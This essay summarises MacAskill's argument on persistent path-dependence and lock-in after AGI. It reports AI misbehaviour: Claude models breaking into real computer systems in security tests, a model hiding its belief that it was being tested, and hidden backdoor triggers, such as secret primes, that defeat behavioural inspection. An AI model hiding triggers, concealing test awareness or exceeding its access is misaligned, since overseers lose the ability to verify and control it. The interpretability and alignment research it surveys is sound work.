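# Persistent Path-Dependence: William MacAskill's Argument That This Century's Choices Could Shape the Long-Run Future

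## What the essay argues and what it means by persistent path-dependence

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is an essay by William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, on whether present choices can predictably affect the very distant future. It is the fourth part of his series *Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill is a senior research fellow at Forethought and co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argued for longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now, to a general audience.

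A longtermist needs some way of affecting the long-run future, and MacAskill thinks that preventing human extinction is not the only one. Many people believe it is, because the effects of everything else fade or become unpredictable. MacAskill argues that several developments could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts, and that they are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. They are institutions that AI systems enforce, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the large-scale design of new beings, and people's ability to rewrite their own beliefs and desires. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can, has a reasonable chance of arriving in that period. AGI could start an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which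 AI systems improve AI, and other technologies would then follow within years or decades. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to be worth trying to steer. He guesses that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value.

### Surviving and Flourishing

The series treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid such a catastrophe. MacAskill measures Flourishing on a scale where 100% is a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

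Suppose that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, figures MacAskill describes as close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% with the risk unchanged would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Even a modest rise in Flourishing, from 10% to 12.5%, would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

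The low figure for Flourishing is contestable, and MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse devote the second and third essays to defending it. But even if the figure is right, it only measures how much there is to gain. Whether anyone can achieve that gain is a separate question, and MacAskill regards doubts about it as the strongest argument against his position. If nobody can predictably improve the futures in which humanity survives, the 72 points are out of reach and only the two points are left to work for.

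### The wash-out objection

To make the objection precise, MacAskill says that the effects of an action wash out by a certain time if the action makes no predictable difference, or a negligible one, to the value of anything after that time. Because only predictable differences count, an action can alter everything that comes after it and its effects can still wash out. A delayed train, for example, changes who meets whom, and so in time which people are born. After a thousand years the whole population may be different from the one that would otherwise have lived. But nobody could have predicted whether the change would be for better or worse, so the delay makes no difference to the expected value of that later world.

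Extinction looks like an exception because nothing reverses it. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made this point to MacAskill in a written debate, Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Mogensen wrote that extinction is forever, whereas attempts to improve values and institutions seem far more exposed to wash-out unless some event locks the improvement in. Together with the division into two factors, this argument implies that longtermists should not work on Flourishing.

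People who accept the objection have a long-term reason to pursue only part of Surviving. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, calls the objection "persistence skepticism" and explains this consequence. A stable worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would. But a consistent sceptic must suppose that the tyranny's effects will fade like everything else's, and so has a long-term reason to prevent only the end of the civilisation that humans began.

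Longtermists' own priorities seem to have moved the other way. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* says that people who a decade ago worried mostly about events that would kill everyone now more often work on dangers such as extreme concentration of power. It calls the shift puzzling, since the reasons for concentrating on extinction still look clear. The shift was a mistake if the wash-out objection is sound.

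### How special is extinction?

MacAskill first replies that extinction is a less exceptional case than it seems. The usual argument for preventing it rests on only one value judgement, that a future containing civilisation is better in expectation than an empty one. But human extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty, in which case that judgement would not be enough.

Another civilisation could replace humanity if we went extinct. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop high intelligence, cumulative culture and technology, and would rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region of space at around 50%. Taking both figures as 50%, the chance that neither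 would happen is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that another civilisation would occupy the region.

If a replacement civilisation would be exactly as good, in expectation, as a human one, then 75% of the value secured by preventing extinction would have come about anyway. Preventing extinction adds only the remaining quarter, so MacAskill says it might be worth 75% less than it would seem to someone who overlooked replacements. He offers the number as an illustration, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind it.

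One of them concerns the kind of catastrophe. The first 50% applies to an event that kills humans but spares most other mammals, as an engineered pandemic might. MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If nothing on Earth can rebuild, only aliens could settle the region, so it has a 50% chance of staying empty and the discount drops from 75% to 50%.

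Mogensen doubts that human-like intelligence would return even after a pandemic. At Tremlett's symposium, citing Russell Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence*, he found it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend towards cumulative technological culture, so a lineage of clever mammals could survive for a very long time without developing one. If the chance of a second technological species is one in ten, the region has a 45% chance of staying empty (0.9 × 0.5), which gives a discount of 55%. The evidence is thin on both sides, since technological civilisation has arisen only once on Earth, and the estimate for aliens is no firmer.

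The calculation also treats occupation as all or nothing, assuming that aliens would use about as much of the region's resources as humanity's descendants would have. It further assumes that a civilisation starting a few hundred million years late would lose nothing important through the delay.

The assumption of equal value matters more than any of these. If human extinction would leave the region empty a quarter of the time, the gain from preventing it, as a share of the value of a human future, is 1 − 0.75*r*, where *r* is the value of a replacement relative to a human civilisation. If replacements would be half as good as humans, the gain is 62.5%. If they would be a third better, the gain is zero, and if they would be better still, preventing extinction would do harm. So anyone who favours preventing extinction for the sake of the long term has to believe that the likely replacements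 would not be much better than humanity.

Defenders of the wash-out objection who think nobody can predict the quality of far-future civilisations should treat all of them as equally good in expectation, and so accept the discount. If they instead reject the discount because aliens or intelligent raccoons would do worse than people, they are making the kind of prediction the objection was supposed to rule out. MacAskill still thinks extinction matters, because even a quarter of an enormous value is enormous. At the symposium he put the chance that this century brings a point of no return, after which technological intelligence never evolves again on Earth, at between 1% and 5%. But once the case for preventing extinction depends on comparing possible civilisations, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also compare different human futures.

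### The three conditions

To answer the objection fully, MacAskill must identify effects other than those of extinction that do not wash out. He calls an effect a case of persistent path-dependence if it meets three conditions. It must be path-dependent, meaning it could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

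The conditions correspond to a scheme MacAskill used in *What We Owe the Future* to judge the long-term importance of events, which MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) set out formally in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. The significance of a state of affairs is the average value it adds per unit of time, its persistence is how long it lasts, and its total value is the product of the two. Contingency is how much of that total depends on the event in question, given what would have happened otherwise. Path-dependence in the essay is the same as contingency, persistence has the same meaning in both, and the effect on expected value corresponds to significance. Because the factors multiply, an effect that scores close to zero on any one of them is worth little, however well it scores on the others.

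An invented case meets all three conditions. A world government chooses, by a margin of one vote, between a constitution that allows officials to torture prisoners and one that forbids it. AGI systems then enforce the winning constitution for as long as civilisation lasts. (The example assumes that such enforcement is possible.) One changed vote would have reversed the result, the result lasts, and anyone can tell in advance which constitution would make the future worse.

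Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was immensely significant and its rise was hardly inevitable, but it lacked persistence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that it lasted 12 years.

A keyboard layout could meet every condition except significance. MacAskill and colleagues give the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards as an example of a feature of the world that one might evaluate. If typists never gave QWERTY up, it would last forever, and it could easily have been different, but the future would be almost exactly as good with another layout. An effect can also fail the significance condition when the stakes are high. If two rival constitutions would lead to very different worlds but nobody has any idea which world would be better, choosing between them doesn't change the expected value of the future.

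Contingency is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that slavery might still exist today if not for the early abolitionists. Plant (2023), in a review of the book titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, found this hard to believe, since other rights movements suggest that many people come to the same ideas at about the same time. Even on the generous assumption that the abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, if freedom then lasts a million years, they account for only 300 of them, or 0.03%, because the rest would have come anyway. Plant also said that the book contained no historical example that convincingly met all three criteria.

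The essay does not depend on such examples. MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that almost nothing in the past has had effects of this kind, but he says in a footnote that he does not believe this. Extinct species stay extinct, and preserved information remains available. An early invention brought forward all later technological progress, so every later generation was richer than it would otherwise have been. These are better candidates than abolition because nothing else was going to produce the same result. But they show persistence only up to the present, and the essay requires effects that last for a meaningful fraction of a lifetime that might run to millions of years or far longer.

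### Why MacAskill distrusts the term "lock-in"

The usual term in these discussions is lock-in, which MacAskill uses reluctantly because it suggests a condition that society enters and then cannot leave. The philosopher Toby Ord used it in roughly that sense in *The Precipice* (2020), writing of key aspects of civilisation's future that become almost impossible to change. A definition based on what is possible leaves out some of the most worrying cases, in which nobody is trapped. A ruling group could shape society to its liking for a million years, able to change course at any time but never wanting to. MacAskill considers this among the central cases that a concept of lock-in ought to cover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's wording for a related reason. It requires specifying which beings have the option of making a change, and that is unclear when somebody has designed those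 beings to dislike the change.

Another approach is to call a society locked in if its present state will very probably persist. The mathematical model for this is an absorbing state, which a randomly changing system never leaves once it has entered. Whether a society counts as locked in then depends on how finely its state is described. A pleasant and free society that simply carries on for some thousands of years counts as locked in on a coarse description, which seems wrong. It also seems wrong that a society condemned to endless cycles of boom and bust does not count on a fine description, because its condition keeps changing.

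MacAskill's more important complaint is that a society's course can be set while the society is still changing. He imagines that either the United States or China becomes the world's dominant power after someone builds superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. In either case, the system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still make a lasting difference to the outcome.

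The best definition MacAskill knows of, from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, covers this example because it defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less so afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. This doesn't require the world to stop changing. They are most concerned with global value lock-in, in which powerful actors who could once have come to adopt any of many different values all end up with values from a much smaller range, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. To count, this condition should last at least millions of years, though it need not last forever.

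In the American and Chinese case, suppose that ten kinds of long-run political order are possible before the contest. An American victory leaves six of them likely, and a Chinese victory leaves a different six, with two in common. Neither victory determines the final order, but each makes it less uncertain by eliminating four candidates. Global value lock-in requires more than this. If argument could still lead the winning country's leaders or citizens to adopt almost any set of values, its dominance has narrowed the range of likely governments without locking in the world's values. Lock-in would occur only if the people with power, and their successors, were very unlikely to adopt values outside some limited range.

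The definition doesn't settle whether a fall from ten candidates to six counts as lock-in, since "notable" uncertainty and a "much smaller" set have no exact thresholds. For this reason, MacAskill regards lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two. He adds that the word caused a good deal of confusion in drafts of the essay, and that it can lead people to underestimate what smaller changes of direction might achieve. The definition also leaves open whether lock-in is bad. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current opinions from the settled views of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to an objection.

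The vagueness of "lock-in" affects disagreements about how likely it is. At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill judged lock-in this century to be quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, but he added that much might depend on what lock-in meant. *Beyond Existential Risk* has since used the term to mean that civilisation enters, or is drawn towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This is closer to the idea of a persisting state that MacAskill had criticised five months earlier.

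MacAskill still gives lock-in events a special place. In his reply to Mogensen, he compared history to billiards, saying that most of the long-term importance of path-dependence today comes from its influence on a later lock-in event. On this view, a law about the rights of digital minds could matter in the long run without surviving for a million years, as long as it is in force, or in people's minds, when they make the decision that does last.

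## How technology could let people fix values for the long run

Nobody has come close to fixing values for a million years, which is an obvious reason to doubt that anyone could. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill replies that past rulers failed for reasons that technology could remove. They died, could not precisely choose the next generation's values, and could not set up institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. He adds that past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will last forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

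Four of the six developments MacAskill lists could remove these limits: AGI-enforced institutions, immortality, the design of new beings, and people's ability to rewrite their own minds.

### AGI-enforced institutions

MacAskill describes four steps that a country, alliance or company could take to make a constitution last forever if it dominated the world after AGI arrived. First, it would align an AGI with the constitution, by building a system that understands the text and has the goal of enforcing it. Second, it would give the AGI the power to do so. The AGI could run the country directly, or every military and police robot could be designed to obey the constitution, stop people from building disloyal robots, and refer disputes to the AGI. Third, the dominant power would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in many places. Fourth,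 as working AGIs learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they had kept their goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

A single country could fix values within its borders without dominating the world, and those values would last if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of power.

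In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the detailed case that this would work. They argue that an institution with AGI could preserve information about its founders' goals, carry out those goals faithfully, and prevent others from disrupting it.

Writing preserves too little of what people think to fix their values for the long run. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too few of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a technology invented since. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain) or an AGI that had questioned the people whose values it was preserving at length about difficult cases.

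Keeping the stored mind intact is the easiest part. Digital data consist of discrete bits, so a computer can store several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between resets, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a trillion with three copies and about one in a hundred thousand trillion with five. Long computations need similar protection, because one early error can spoil everything that follows, but the hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation with a million times as many operations (10³⁶ instead of 10³⁰) would need only about a fifth more hardware.

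A meteor that hits a computer would destroy every copy of a bit stored on it, so the institution must also keep copies in different places. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed by accident in any week, and the institution replaces every lost site by the following week. With six sites, the chance of losing all of them together at some point in a billion years is about 5%. With eight, it is about 1 in 200,000. These figures assume that the sites fail independently, which would not be true in a worldwide catastrophe or a coordinated attack.

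To last, the institution has to survive both of those. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the natural risk of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, an institution as fragile as present-day humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI systems to do much better. Biological diseases don't infect them. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are a global danger mainly because their dust can blot out the sun for a few years, and a civilisation running on nuclear power or stored energy could wait that out. The civilisation would have to settle other star systems to outlast the Earth.

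To guard against human enemies, a dominant institution could run more loyal AGIs than there are people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. The authors think it would probably only need to stop people from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or escaping into unsettled space. The main exception they see is alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution at first contact, but they expect contact to be billions of years away.

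They regard the arguments about storage and disruption as solid, but are less certain that AGIs would carry out the founders' goals faithfully. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

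The authors claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal even its founders could never change. They also allow that most people might reach similar views about what is good after thinking for long enough, in which case it would matter much less who built the institution. MacAskill's argument requires more than feasibility, because the effects must be contingent as well as persistent.

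### Applying an old goal to new cases

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but an AGI's goals can still change while its programs run correctly. An AGI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, what it learns might change them.

A constitution might give every person one vote, but centuries later digital people might be able to copy themselves a million times on the eve of an election. The constitution's text, though perfectly preserved, would not settle whether each copy may vote. The institution could load the original AGI and ask it, but someone would first have to explain copying and how society works by then, and a slanted explanation could bias the ruling.

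*AGI and Lock-in* proposes loading many copies of the original, giving each the facts and arguments in a different order, and having them compare their conclusions. Less-informed versions could also supervise more-informed ones and raise the alarm if the more-informed versions seem to have abandoned a rule. If disagreement persists, the institution could pick an option that is merely acceptable and avoid the question in future. An extremely cautious institution could halt philosophy and technological progress so that fewer new questions arise.

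These safeguards are less reliable than the ones for storage. Majority voting removes independent errors, but copies of one mind have the same blind spots, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead them all. Halting philosophy would reduce this danger, but many founders would refuse to give philosophy up.

But an institution can affect how good the future is without following its founders' intentions perfectly. The enforcer of a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline devices and still prevent every obvious violation. Imperfect interpretation is a more serious problem for founders who want to preserve a subtle ideal.

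### The alignment assumption

This works only if the builders can give an AGI the goal they intend. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The AGI need not be much more capable than a human, and its values need only be similar to those of its makers. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban rival systems.

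AI companies already attempt something like the first of MacAskill's steps. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends and warns that Claude might not always live up to them. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards in security tests, broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these and a similar incident partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models' alignment, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, either of which would be dangerous in an AGI with an army.

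Training that works in one setting may also fail in another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for a permanent institution because its founders cannot train it on disputes that will arise in a million years.

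Some results are more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score but not its results in separate audits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise remedies for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best remedies also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, and they outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. But the study covered faults that public benchmarks already measure, and no benchmark exists for loyalty to a constitution in unforeseen circumstances.

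This evidence makes it doubtful that anyone could safely build a permanent institution now. It bears less on the claim in *AGI and Lock-in* that well-funded builders could eventually do it with plenty of time. But they may not get that time. If developers deploy AGI widely before they solve alignment, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. That would do little to support the wash-out objection, since these systems could use the same copies and checks to preserve goals that no human chose.

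### Treaties between rivals

MacAskill extends the scheme to treaties. Two countries could avoid conflict by having AGIs enforce an agreement between them. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. He thinks such verification is possible in principle if interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, advances far enough for people to understand an AGI's weights clearly.

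Testing how the AIs behave would not be enough. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an AI could wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but finding them may be practically impossible. A country could pick two secret primes, publish their product, and build AI soldiers that obey the treaty until someone shows them the primes. The other country's inspectors could run tests for years without triggering the betrayal, so they would have to find the hidden trigger in the AIs' weights.

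Nobody can read weights that well yet. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into meaningful components. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Smith describes that change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

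Models' written reasoning, which is easier to inspect than their internal computation, is also becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thoughts. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers have had more success with partial readings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of modified models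 with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of Anthropic's monitoring already relies on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A treaty inspector would face a harder task than these auditors. The inspector would have to show that a system has no secret loyalty, even though its makers may have built it to defeat inspection and may not hand over an unmodified version for comparison. The inspector would also have to check that the machines in the field run the same weights that were inspected. Two countries might avoid some of these problems by designing the enforcer together from the start, a possibility that *AGI and Lock-in* raises. If verification never becomes good enough, treaties of this kind will not work between rivals who distrust each other. A single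 dominant power could still enforce its own constitution, because it would not have to prove anything to anyone else.

### Immortality

Rulers who never died might not need a faithful institution to preserve their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin being able, in the 1950s, to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted forever without outside interference. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep biological rulers in power.

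The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the replacement of leaders by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. Both claims can be true if death matters most in regimes that can already survive coups and wars. Immortality would then do little for a ruler who has not dealt with those threats.

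The copies of Stalin meant to deal with coups might cause them. Finnveden and his co-authors warn that people have partly selfish goals, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A general with Stalin's mind would have Stalin's ambition and his suspicion of colleagues, and would know that the ruler had both too. A ruler would be safer with AGIs that cared about the regime and not about their own position, but building them would again require solving the alignment problem.

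### Designed beings

A ruler who accepted death could try to choose the values of everyone who came afterwards. MacAskill expects that, after AGI, the vast majority of new beings will be AIs whose makers can choose their preferences. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks a dictator could then rule people who sincerely supported him because he had designed them to, unlike the population in *The Handmaid's Tale*, much of which secretly dislikes the regime. The dictator would not need to watch or coerce them if he knew for certain that they would never rebel.

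Developers are a long way from that kind of certainty. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. Some of this variation reflects deliberate changes in training, but a ruler who wanted to do without police would need much finer control.

Designed beings could also stop moral change in a free society. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, it depends on new people whose moral views nobody has fixed in advance. Well-meaning parents and companies could end it by each giving new minds the views that seemed decent at the time. If parents in a slave-owning society had had this power, they might have made sure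 their children never doubted slavery.

MacAskill offers this only as a possibility. Adults also change their minds when they hear good arguments, and if most moral progress happens that way, designed minds could continue it as long as their makers left them open to persuasion. So the technology alone does not determine whether values stop changing, but it gives the first designers unusual influence over the outcome, because beings made to resist persuasion may design others like themselves.

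### Strong self-modification

People can already change their own preferences a little, for example by finding new friends or meditating. MacAskill expects that they will later be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be simplest for digital people, whose minds consist of code or weights that someone could edit. A religious zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain of a faith. A political extremist might prove his loyalty by making his support for a party irrevocable. Ordinary people might face pressure to make themselves permanently abhor the views their community condemns.

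If people could edit their own preferences, they might adopt some that they would later refuse to change. Someone who wants to obey a religious teacher may lose that desire over time, but if they also want to keep it, they have a reason to refuse any edit that would remove it. An early, perhaps hasty, choice could then determine what they believe for as long as they live. MacAskill thinks this is a long-term concern only if the people who modify themselves also hold power for an extremely long time.

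The same technology could make societies less stable. People who could redesign themselves and their descendants might experiment so widely that values changed faster than ever before. Anyone who had fixed their values would then lose out to people who could still adapt.

But someone can fix a goal and remain flexible about how to achieve it. An AGI devoted to spreading a religion has as much reason to adopt a better weapon or a cheaper source of energy as one devoted to getting rich. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that, once people have solved alignment, values will constrain AGIs' behaviour much less than they constrain humans'. The objection is stronger where fixed values get in the way of success. An institution that bans new technology to avoid value drift could fall behind, and so could a zealot with unshakeable false beliefs about engineering.

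Even then, falling behind is fatal only if rivals can take advantage of it. Adaptable groups displace rigid ones by winning wars, attracting their members or taking over their resources. If a single government controls the world and has as many loyal AGIs as it needs, a small group with a better idea has no way to displace it. Adaptable neighbours also cannot remove a rigid regime if they cannot conquer its territory.

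The objection depends on competition lasting. If competition continues and strongly favours certain values, those values might win no matter who starts ahead, and choices made this century would have little effect on the outcome.

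## Why upheavals might end, and how short rule could become permanent

Competition has kept societies changing, but regimes have also fallen to new weapons, famines, revolts and their own bad decisions. A sceptic can expect from this record that later events will undo whatever people arrange this century.

MacAskill replies that these shocks may also stop, just as technology could remove the limits on rulers' control. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he also lists the spread of broad values, such as liberal rather than authoritarian ones, as a past effect that may have lasted until now.

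One reader of the essay reduced the reply to two premises: changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions, and these underlying changes will slow greatly after a burst of growth from advanced AI and the settlement of space. It follows that values and institutions will change more slowly too, so getting them into a good state beforehand is very valuable.

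Geometry gives some support to the premise about slowing. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes that a spacefaring civilisation would expand at a roughly constant speed, so the volume it occupies would grow with the cube of time. After a million years of expansion, that volume would take 260,000 years to double, whereas the world economy now doubles within a few decades.

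The premise about causes is weaker, because it accounts for "much of" the change rather than all of it. People also change their values because of arguments and religious movements. If a fifth of moral change has such causes and continues at its present rate, a million years would still bring as much change as 200,000 years at today's overall rate. So a general slowdown isn't enough, and MacAskill looks at particular sources of disruption that might disappear.

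### Fewer shocks

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point when people have discovered essentially every important technology. After that, nobody could upset the balance of power with a new weapon or source of wealth. Rulers would benefit even before then, since discoveries should become rarer as fewer remain. MacAskill also expects advanced AI to make better forecasts, so that rulers less often lose power by mistake, and he expects societies to keep getting better at coping with floods, droughts and disease.

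Upheavals could still occur on the way to technological maturity. Tarsney, drawing on Ord, notes that the existential risks that most worry people today were mostly unimaginable a century ago and arose from growing technological power. More discoveries could bring more such risks before discoveries run out. Forecasting also has limits, because tiny differences in a complex system can grow into large ones. Even with an excellent model of society, a ruler might be unable to measure society's present state precisely enough to foresee a revolt. And if the rebels have equally good AI advisers, better forecasting doesn't clearly favour the ruler.

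### A single dominant power

MacAskill argues that a world government, or one country far stronger than all the others, would escape the outside pressure that has forced past regimes to change. Even in the extreme case of a global dictator, the future would remain partly open, since the dictator might give up power or think carefully about what to do with it. But MacAskill considers careful thought less likely in someone who never has to answer an opponent. He also expects dictators to be worse than average people, because those who seek power more often have traits such as sadism and psychopathy.

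An intelligence explosion might produce a dominant power. If AI capabilities grew faster than exponentially, a small lead could soon become decisive. Control of space could have a similar effect, because the Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario in which someone uses asteroid material to build a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The first panels would power the production of more. In the post's model, a rival who started four years late would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up, 80 times the original $500 million. The numbers come from unpublished modelling, and commenters questioned whether they matter. One argued that no group with the necessary technology would let a rival get a year's head start. Another suspected that growth on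 Earth could already give someone a decisive lead, in which case the contest in space would make little difference.

### Borders that nobody can move

Conquest could stop even without a dominant power if conditions became defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory or resources was much easier and cheaper than taking them. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers developed ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, attackers would have no new technology left to develop, and several powers could keep their territory and resources indefinitely.

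MacAskill distinguishes this from whether destroying things is easier than protecting them. Nuclear weapons destroy cities easily, yet they favour defence, because a weak country that has them can deter a much stronger invader.

MacAskill thinks star systems would more likely than not be easier to defend than to attack, though he is not confident. An invader would have to move resources across light years, and the defender would probably see them coming. The defender could keep moving valuable targets at random, so the attacker would know only where they had been years before. A cloud of dust around the system would make a fast approach dangerous, because at nearly the speed of light even a grain hits with explosive force. Finally, if the defender could credibly threaten to destroy the system's resources, the attacker would have nothing to gain.

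Rob Wiblin's 2026 video for 80,000 Hours presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between neighbouring galaxies. Lasers arrive without warning, but attackers in the Andromeda galaxy would have to aim using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Projectiles can steer, but one travelling at 90% of the speed of light would give up to 250,000 years' warning, and the defender would only have to nudge it off course. Invaders would have to slow down, which takes a great deal of fuel. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's observation that braking would also reveal them, since a rocket's exhaust would point at the defenders and even a magnetic sail would radiate heat.

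MacAskill's claim is about star systems, which may be only a few light years apart, and defense is harder over these shorter distances. At five light years, the same projectile would arrive less than seven months after the light from its launch. A laser's aim would be ten years out of date when the beam arrived, instead of five million. Wiblin also stresses that the defender must be technologically mature, dispersed and prepared. A young settlement clustered around one planet would be an easy target, and every settlement would be like this when people first divide up space.

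Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology and in moving and tracking spacecraft favour attackers in conflicts near the Earth. Because the argument is limited to such conflicts, it doesn't contradict Millidge's, but it suggests that early claims could be seized before distance protected their holders.

JordanStone (2025) raises a more sweeping objection in the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. JordanStone accepts that war has usually favoured defence but predicts that, at the limits of technology, destruction will defeat any defence. The main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and tears apart all matter. JordanStone puts the chance that this is physically possible at 50%, and argues that with enough independent settlements and enough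 time, somebody would almost certainly set off a catastrophe of this kind.

Nobody could conquer territory with such a weapon, so this isn't offence-dominance in MacAskill's sense. Deterrence might restrain most people who had one, but not someone who wanted to end all suffering by destroying everything. If the objection is right, civilisation's future is much shorter than longtermists hope, but it doesn't follow that the effects of early choices would fade while civilisation lasted.

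### Who gets the stars

Space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion because launching the probes would take little energy. MacAskill, citing work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

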